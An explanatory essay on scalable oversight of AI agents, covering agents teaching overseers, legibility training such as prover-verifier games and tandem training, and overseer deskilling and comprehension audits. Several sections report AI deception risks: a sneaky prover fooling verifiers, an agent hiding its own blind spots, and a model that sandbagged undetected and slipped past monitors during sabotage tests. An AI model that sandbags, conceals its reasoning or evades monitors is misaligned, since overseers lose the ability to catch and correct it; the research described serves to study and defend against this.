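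Studies of an agent's teaching need to compare it with both no training and practice alone. Suppose hospital managers judge 20 new reports a month after the training. Those taught by an agent get 13 right, those who practised on their own get 14, and those with no training get 10. The agent's lessons added 3 correct judgements, while practice added 4. Researchers who left out the practice group would see only the agent's gain over no training and would recommend the agent.

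Trattner also proposes dividing the AI users into two groups. One would see the AI's verdict immediately, and the other would see the evidence and commit to a judgement first. If the second group did better a month later, designers would know that the order matters, but not whether the group benefited from the extra effort or from being less influenced by the AI's answer.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, ran a test close to this one with the board game Othello. 111 people played the end of a game with an AI coach that would reveal the best move on request, and another 100 played without help. Both groups then played two new, related endings alone.

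| | With coach first | No coach |
|---|---|---|
| Discs held in the first puzzle (of 64) | 27.26 | 21.52 |
| Advantage in the new puzzles, unaided | 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09) | – |
| Self-rated success in the new puzzles | 2.95 | 2.51 |

The coach clearly helped people while it was available, but the benefit nearly vanished when they played alone. They still felt more successful than people who had never had a coach. An overseer's belief that she has learned to judge an agent's work is therefore poor evidence that she has.

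People who explained their own thinking to the coach tended to play better alone later (a correlation of 0.36). Those who asked for the answer tended to play worse alone (−0.22), although they had tended to score better in the coached game. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs in the new puzzles than those with no coach. They may have been more engaged, since nobody was assigned to think aloud, although measures of their skill beforehand didn't explain the difference. The new puzzles came straight after the coached one, so the study didn't measure what people retained. The coach also gave answers freely, so a system built to teach might do better. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which explaining why one choice was better than another improved people's unaided decisions more than explaining only the AI's choice.

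Another test is whether the overseer can predict what the agent will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward prediction, a person sees a new input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual prediction, she sees how the agent handled one case and predicts what it would do if a detail changed. For example, she might be asked whether the agent would have counted deaths at home if the admissions data had included them.

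She could score well by always predicting what the agent usually does, and even beating that score isn't enough by itself. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as a minimal requirement for understanding and notes that predicting well doesn't necessarily make people better at working with an AI. An overseer might correctly predict that the agent will leave out deaths without realising that it shouldn't.

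Kim and colleagues also suggest testing predictions on new examples, and using language models in place of human pupils during development because testing people is slow and expensive. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can bypass the explanation. A model might predict the right answer from what it already knows, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the explanation had taught it.

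The most direct test of overseers is whether they catch planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) inserted mistakes into an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reports something that isn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it misses something that is.

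Noticing an error also had little effect on what the experts did. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. A trial of teaching should therefore record both whether overseers notice an error and what they do about it, because patients don't benefit if the manager learns to spot missing outcomes but still signs the report.

### Who chooses the lessons?

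The agent doing the teaching is also the one being supervised. The hospital's agent could teach the manager to check sample sizes, dates and arithmetic, which are all worth checking, but never mention patients who drop out of the count. She would then pass all its quizzes and approve the next misleading report more confidently than before.

This can happen without a plan to deceive. Kim and colleagues point out that models don't know why they behave as they do, so an agent may be unable to teach its own weaknesses. Training on people's ratings could make the problem worse, because a lesson that leaves the manager feeling capable would probably score better than one that shows her how much she misses.

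To teach an overseer well, an agent has to work out which mistakes she overlooks, and a deceptive agent could use the same information to hide mistakes from her. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit a model that deceives successfully, and that examining a model's internal workings may be better for high-stakes uses. As a partial remedy, they suggest that researchers alter the model's internals while it explains itself and look for contradictions between the internals and the explanation, though a hospital couldn't do this. They also expect a deceptive model to struggle to stay consistent through a long conversation, but a manager without expertise might not notice the inconsistency.

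But she can test the lessons on cases that the agent neither chose nor marked. The hospital could give her the same test as an AI assistant, using 20 old evaluations with known faults. Suppose 10 have mistakes in the figures and 10 omit an outcome, and she judges them before and after the agent's lessons.

| Faults she catches | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the figures | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
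| Missing outcomes | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All faults | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The total suggests that the lessons worked, but the breakdown shows what they left out. The hospital can get that part of the training from a statistician, a textbook or another developer's AI without knowing whether the agent omitted the topic on purpose. The hospital should not let the agent see the cases, because it could then teach her those 20 faults and little else.

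This reply is convincing as long as human specialists understand the faults. It is much less convincing for knowledge that only the agent has, because no specialist can write the test. AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the answers for the grandmasters, so a mistake caused by a blind spot in its play would have counted as a correct solution. Chess at least has a result that AlphaZero doesn't control, and when nobody can test a concept directly, Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the player's rating rises. The hospital could likewise check whether the rules its manager approves turn out well for patients, but each rule would already be in force while the hospital waited for the outcomes.

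## Can an agent be trained to be understandable and still perform well?

Developers can reward an agent for intelligibility as well as correctness. Intelligibility is the degree to which a less capable person or model can follow a solution and continue it. In experiments on school mathematics, models trained this way lost between almost none and more than half of their correct answers, depending on the method. None of those experiments used a current model, and only one tested human readers.

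### Why correct answers are not enough

Training on problems with known answers usually rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer, so the wording of its chain of thought affects the reward only if it changes that answer. If a model solves a problem 62% of the time when it reasons in shorthand and 60% when it uses full sentences, training will favour the shorthand, even if nobody else can read it.

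DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model that learned from such rewards, showed "poor readability and language mixing" (quoted in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

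Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 open models. They gave weak models increasingly long opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for helpfulness. The reasoning of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was 70% accurate, ranked first.

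The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but its overall ranking of the 12 models gives only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that accuracy fails to improve readability than that accuracy reduces it.

The most helpful reasoning also tended to be the longest. A weak model can easily process 5,000 tokens, but people had already found Magentic-UI's full trace long and repetitive. In mathematics, weak AI monitors were better at judging solutions from the models whose reasoning ranked high for helpfulness. In graduate-level science, that advantage disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, probably because the monitors lacked the necessary facts. The reward models in the study, which score a model's output during training, gave essentially no credit for helpful reasoning, so developers who want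 it will have to reward it deliberately.

### GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still leave out what an overseer needs. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's tests measured how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in the online essay *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the system card, its technical report on the model, according to The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

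OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is reassuring, but a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags.

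Nobody has shown that rewards for correct answers caused the decrease. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about the architecture's effect on Astra than about other companies copying and extending it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

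### Writing a solution with a weaker partner

West and colleagues propose a way to reward intelligibility without having to define good writing. They count a strong model's solution as intelligible if a weaker model can take over at random points without causing it to fail. Their method, tandem training, adapts an earlier experiment in chess. It changes the strong model and leaves the weak one frozen:

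1. Both models receive the same problem, and a random choice decides which of them starts.
2. The chosen model writes one unit of text, which in this experiment is a word.
3. A coin toss decides who writes the next word, and the models continue this way until the solution is complete.
4. Software checks the final answer.
5. If the answer is right, training makes the strong model more likely to produce that solution. If it is wrong, the researchers discard the attempt.

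The strong model works alone after training, but during training it writes about half the words and has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing any given ten words in a row without interruption. A private shorthand is therefore risky, because the partner will probably have to continue in the middle of it. If, for example, the shorthand's success rate falls from 62% to 20%, while full sentences succeed 45% of the time, the same reward for correct answers now favours full sentences.

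The experiment used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that typically take two to eight steps. The strong model was a version of Llama-2-7b specialised for these problems, and the weak model was the ordinary chat version. The strong model regularly repeated each calculation inside double angle brackets, which the weak model did not do.

| | Answers with the specialist notation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
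| Strong model before training | 99% | 39% |
| After 20 updates | 0% | 33% |
| Later in training | 0% | about 30% |
| With an adjusted training method | 0% | about 40% |
| Weak model | 0% | 24% |

When the strong model trained alone with the same rewards, 99% of its answers kept the notation, so the partner must have caused the change. Its accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, so the partner probably wasn't the main reason for the lost accuracy. West and colleagues suspect that discarding failed attempts meant the model learned mostly from easy problems. Their adjusted method also trains on failed attempts and gives less weight to the weak model's words. They chose its settings based on how often the pair solved a separate set of problems, without looking at the notation.

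In another version, the weak model worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The strong model switched from English to its partner's language within 80 updates for Bulgarian and within 50 for the other three. With a French-speaking partner, its accuracy settled at 22% to 24% under the simple method and stayed above 30% under the adjusted one. These results also show that the strong model adapts to whatever its partner does, so a partner with poor habits might teach it those too.

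The test was easy. Llama-2 dates from 2023, the problems need only elementary arithmetic, and no people read the solutions. The notation repeated calculations already in the text, so the model lost little by dropping it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a technique that the weak model can't follow at all. The strong model would have to find a simpler method, and for some problems there may not be one.

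Continuing a solution is also easier than judging it. A weak partner could help write the hospital's report and correctly subtract 170 from 200 without ever asking about deaths at home.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a method closely related to tandem training, but with only one handoff. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and give the model an extra reward if another model can finish the reasoning correctly. According to Roytburg and colleagues, this improved the models' abilities, but the work did not show an effect on readability.

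### Helpful and sneaky provers

Before tandem training, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model against a checker instead of a partner. In their prover-verifier game, based on a 2021 proposal, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover is trained to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

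The game is designed to meet two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even when the prover tries to disguise it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome only when both conditions hold, though real models can only approximate this.

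Training proceeds in rounds. A fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, and then the prover trains against it. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the examples for the next verifier. The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above the average for that problem and role:

| Role | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
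| Helpful | Gains the difference | Loses the difference |
| Sneaky | Loses the difference | Gains the difference |

Any solution that scores below the average earns −1, so the helpful prover loses reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. This pushes it towards readable solutions, but probably also away from some correct ones.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Contractors with the same 45-second limit became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

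This is the best evidence here that training a model to satisfy a small model can also help people. However, the contractors were checking grade-school mathematics under time pressure, which differs from checking work they could not have done even with unlimited time.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover ended up performing poorly and writing solutions that were hard to read. With equal power, the prover performed well, but its solutions were still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused this pattern. If the pattern is real, developers can't keep using the same small verifier as their agents improve. They also don't know where a human overseer would fall on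 this scale.

### The price of a checkable answer

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many more errors the overseer catches. Suppose she catches 25% of the errors in the unreadable model's work and 80% in the readable model's, and never rejects a correct answer.

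| In 1,000 tasks | Unreadable model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 600 |
| Errors she catches | 50 | 320 |
| Errors she accepts | 150 | 80 |

With the readable model, she accepts 70 fewer errors but sends back 270 more tasks. If somebody then redoes those tasks correctly, the readable model is the better choice only if preventing one accepted error is worth redoing about four tasks. If readability raised her catch rate only to 60%, she would accept 160 errors, more than with the unreadable model.

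Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and training penalises it for making a wrong answer look too convincing. Another translator is trained in the sneaky role.

On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and its translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of the gap. They found the translations shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people could check them more easily.

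They call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the original, but it may not show how the solver reached that answer. A translated account of an agent's work could list sensible steps that the agent never took, so an overseer would still need the log.

### Rewarding what a student can do afterwards

Training could also reward an explanation based on what the reader can do after reading it. Researchers have tried this with AI tutors, but with simulated students instead of people.

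In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model receives a problem and its solution and writes an explanation. Its reward is higher if the explanation makes a student model more likely to produce the solution, and if each step is a likely continuation for that student. The second condition discourages leaps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

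An AI tutor can raise a student's score more easily by giving away the answer than by teaching. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) balances the student's success against a penalty for giving away answers. The paper acknowledges that nobody had validated the approach with real students.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. After the conversation, the student attempts a new version of the problem and sees only its own side of the conversation. The tutor earns the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

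reward = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so the reward is 0.25. If the score falls, the tutor loses the difference, and overlong tutoring reduces any gain. The tutor gets a penalty instead of this reward if it makes factual errors or hands over the solution.

| Training method | Student's average gain | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
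|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Testing on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |

The simulated student gained about as much from copying the answer as from working it out, so even this careful test could not distinguish teaching from giving the answer away. The comparison used one small model, with one training run per method. A larger tutor trained with the full method gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training.

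The larger tutor also learned habits that nobody had specified. It asked for justification in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%, and stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but the reward covered only one. An overseer who will have to judge future reports alone needs this kind of independent practice.

In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor with students who responded only to certain kinds of help, such as a worked step or an explanation of their latest mistake. The tutor had to discover which kind each student needed. The students solved 36% of problems unaided, 48.6% after help from an untrained tutor and 69.0% after help from the trained one. A tutor trained only with students who accepted any kind of help raised the score to 52.0%, so adapting to different students seems to matter.

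These gains are weaker evidence of learning, because the students retook the same problem and could still see the conversation. The rules kept the tutor from revealing the final answer, but it could supply many of the solution steps. Human teachers preferred the trained tutor in 79.6% of comparisons, but they were judging its teaching rather than learning from it.

*StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to real learners. Each episode of the tutor's training starts with a wrong chess move from a real student's records. The tutor gives advice, a model trained to imitate students chooses a new move, and a chess program measures the improvement. This tutor was better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Developers could perhaps build a similar simulator from overseers' recorded mistakes, though it would have to predict how overseers respond to advice as well as what they get wrong.

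None of these five projects based its reward on the later success of human students. Macina and colleagues estimate each gain from 16 fresh attempts by the same simulated student. A human student could not provide these, because people remember what they have seen.

### What each reward can miss

| What earns the reward | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | Nobody else can follow the reasoning |
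| A person's approval | The remaining errors become more convincing |
| A correct solution written with a weak model | The text suits that model but not people |
| A correct solution that a weak verifier accepts | The prover gives up accuracy or exploits the verifier |
| A checkable translation with the same answer | The translation doesn't show how the solver found it |
| A student's later success | The tutor gives away answers or neglects long-term learning |

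Most of these methods use a weak model in place of a person. The weak model may share the strong model's vocabulary and blind spots because both learned from similar text. Macina and colleagues add that simulated students lack human working memory, emotions and misconceptions. The results with contractors in the prover-verifier experiment offer some hope that readability carries over to people, but a developer should test this for each new kind of work and group of readers.

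Readable text can still be unfaithful, as the experiments with planted hints showed. A tandem-trained model would get full reward for a clear, correct solution that had nothing to do with how it found the answer. Calibration training doesn't solve this either, since it rewards accurate confidence, nor does debate training, which rewards winning arguments.

Rewarding the chain of thought directly could make it less honest. Suppose the developer penalises the hospital's agent for writing in its reasoning that it will leave out deaths because they spoil the result. The agent can avoid the penalty by including the deaths, or by leaving them out without saying so in its reasoning. In the second case, the report is just as misleading and the monitor has lost its best evidence. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions, though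 they did not test this. Astra's greater control over its own reasoning makes the risk more plausible, although OpenAI doesn't attribute that control to such pressure.

One response is to leave the chain of thought alone and train only a separate report for the overseer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this approach, and the translator uses it. A monitor could then compare the report with the original reasoning. But nothing keeps that reasoning readable, so it could turn into a shorthand that the monitor can't follow either.

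Tandem training may be a compromise, because it penalises joint failure without penalising particular thoughts. It is unknown whether it would still teach models to conceal their reasoning. West and colleagues warn that it could make misleading reasoning more persuasive or help AI systems to collude. A developer could check for concealment by planting the same hints and shortcuts before and after the training, and counting how often the model's reasoning shows that it used them.

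## Does supervising agents wear down the overseer's skill, and what keeps it up?

An overseer needs skill to judge even a clear and honest report. Agents may gradually weaken that skill by taking over the work through which people learn and maintain it. The evidence for this is fairly good for people learning something new with AI help, weaker for experts losing skills they already have, and weaker still for people supervising agents.

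The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), she argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

Suppose a payroll clerk calculates the pay of 200 employees every month. An agent takes over 198 of them and passes her the two it can't resolve. She goes from 2,400 calculations a year to 24. Those 24 are the hardest, and she no longer does the routine ones that showed her what a normal payslip looks like.

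The hospital manager never had the statistical skill her agent uses, so she can't lose it. But she may never acquire it, and she may stop asking questions she is able to ask.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Overseers can also do badly while their skill is intact. Automation bias may lead them to accept a wrong suggestion that they could have corrected. Overseers with approval fatigue have granted so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

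Suppose an agent asks its overseer for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 500 would do harm. If she spends 30 seconds reading each request, she reads for 50 minutes a day and finds one bad request a week. If she stops reading, she saves the 50 minutes and on most days nothing goes wrong, so it seems to her that reading was a waste of time.

Asking her less often may help. If 90 of the 100 requests concern steps that are easy to undo, the agent could take those steps without asking. She could then spend three minutes on each of the other ten and still finish in half an hour. But someone has to decide which steps are easy to undo, which requires knowing what each step does.

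When a study finds that people perform worse after using AI, the remedy depends on the cause. Overseers who have lost skill need practice, while rest helps those who stopped looking carefully because they were tired.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts can lose skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. As part of a trial, the date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

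*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
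|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The last column shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it. This makes the fall harder to interpret, though chance could explain the difference. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could also affect randomised trials of such systems, which find that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. Part of that gain may come from doctors doing worse when the AI is off.

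The patients may have changed instead. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Doctors may also have worked faster, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

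The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though chance could explain the men's drop. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for about 26 of those. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

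In The Hospitalist, the researchers say the results point to "a genuine change in behavior". If so, the doctors probably looked less carefully, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The paper suggests that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. It cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

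Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe. The researchers want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but without such a trial we can't conclude that AI reduced it.

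### Learning to program with an assistant

A randomised trial is less vulnerable to such differences between groups. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two small tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

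The quiz tested whether people understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it, and could find errors in that code. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower on average (p = 0.010), or about 15% of the available marks. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap in its summary of the trial, with averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The difference was greatest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

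The assistant also saved little time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to it. People who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

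| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
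| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people with no AI, so some people still learned while using AI. The people who asked only about concepts were also nearly as fast as those who had the assistant write everything.

But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who learn quickly may ask better questions. The same doubt applies to the Othello players who thought aloud to their coach and later did better alone. Some of these groups are also very small, and Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the AI caused the difference. A trial could test this by assigning some people to ask only about concepts and others to request finished code.

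In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. An employer who tells staff to practise without AI could easily have the same problem.

Later work with students suggests the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and 26 without it scored 69%, but the students without AI remembered more. The memory gap was the same 48 hours later, so the students with AI had learned less initially, not forgotten faster. Twelve of the 29 students with AI could not recall any line of their own submission, compared with one of the 26 without it.

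These students and programmers were using chat assistants. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm skills more, because people don't have to work out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested coding agents and found that students could finish tasks without understanding the code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that such agents help developers keep learning as they work, though a lesson from an agent has the weaknesses already described.

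People can also get better at checking while working with AI. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind improved until the AI's quotations hardly helped them. But they had to judge every sentence, which is much better practice than approving a finished piece of work.

### Does the same thing happen to people who supervise agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents does wear down the overseer's skill: "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame both human weakness and the way companies build agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can follow, and its developers judge it mainly by speed, accuracy and output. The overseer, who is supposed to slow the agent down, is often also the user who wants the job finished.

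They also describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves plans because they sound convincing.
2. The developer counts the approvals as successes and uses them in training.
3. The agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. The overseer reads even less carefully.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the third step, since training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. But their evaluators judged outputs for a short time rather than supervising an agent for months. Nobody has shown the whole loop happening, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a potential risk.

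Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. The research they review includes studies of older automation, essay writing with chatbots and over-trust in AI advice. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, as the colonoscopy study and the programming trial do. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues cover the supervision of agents. They show that experienced developers take shortcuts, but not that these developers used to be more careful. Passi worked on both the position paper and the interview study.

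The paper therefore makes a good case that many agents are hard to supervise, but it doesn't show that supervising them makes people worse at it. To find out, researchers could give overseers work with planted errors, repeat the test six months later, and compare the results with those of colleagues who had kept doing the work themselves.

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference may slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

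### Practice, feedback and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also want organisations to stop rewarding sheer volume of output and to avoid appointing an overseer who benefits from approving the work. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test how well they work for people supervising agents.

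The Polish study suggests that unaided practice may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more practice than most employers would pay for. If their performance really declined, that practice did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she has little chance to learn from the mistake. The payroll clerk would get more feedback, because employees complain when their pay is wrong.

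Planted errors could provide the missing feedback, if the organisation tells the overseer which ones she missed. It can also use them to check whether she is getting worse. If she catches 16 of 20 in spring and 10 of 20 in autumn, the difference is about two standard errors, just enough to suggest a real decline. A fall from 16 to 13 could easily be chance, so the organisation would need more planted errors, or results from several overseers, to detect a decline that small.

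One drawback of testing overseers with planted mistakes is that somebody has to keep those mistakes out of real use. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. Overseers might then concentrate on passing the tests. Indirect signs such as shorter review times are even easier to misread, since an overseer may read faster because she has become more skilled.

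### How much there is to keep up with

AI companies are among the first to face the problem on a large scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's own report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and that AI at least collaborated in more than 90%. Anthropic also says that the share Claude led was below 1% in February, and that it used its own models to make the ratings.

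Here, "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Outsiders can't see how people at these companies review code, so Bodkin and colleagues analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier level, and to 36% for changes with traces of AI.

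These numbers suggest that reviewers were spreading their attention over more code rather than giving less of it. If contributors write 2.8 times as much code and reviewers comment on each line 46% as often, the total number of comments goes up by about 30%. This estimate is rough because it combines a typical contributor's output with an average over all changes. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since someone can read a change closely and have nothing to say.

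### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of AI research rather than the work itself. An auditor chooses a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted the results then have to explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a doctoral oral exam.

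They get little notice, so that they can't learn everything the night before. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. The auditors want to know what they understood when they approved the work, and the required depth varies:

| Subject | Required understanding |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, how and why the work changed | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity |
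| Why the AI model itself behaves as it does | No more than experts in the field generally have |

Nobody has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one person on the team has to be able to answer.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. The company may not discipline anyone for failing, a rule meant to discourage cheating and scapegoating.

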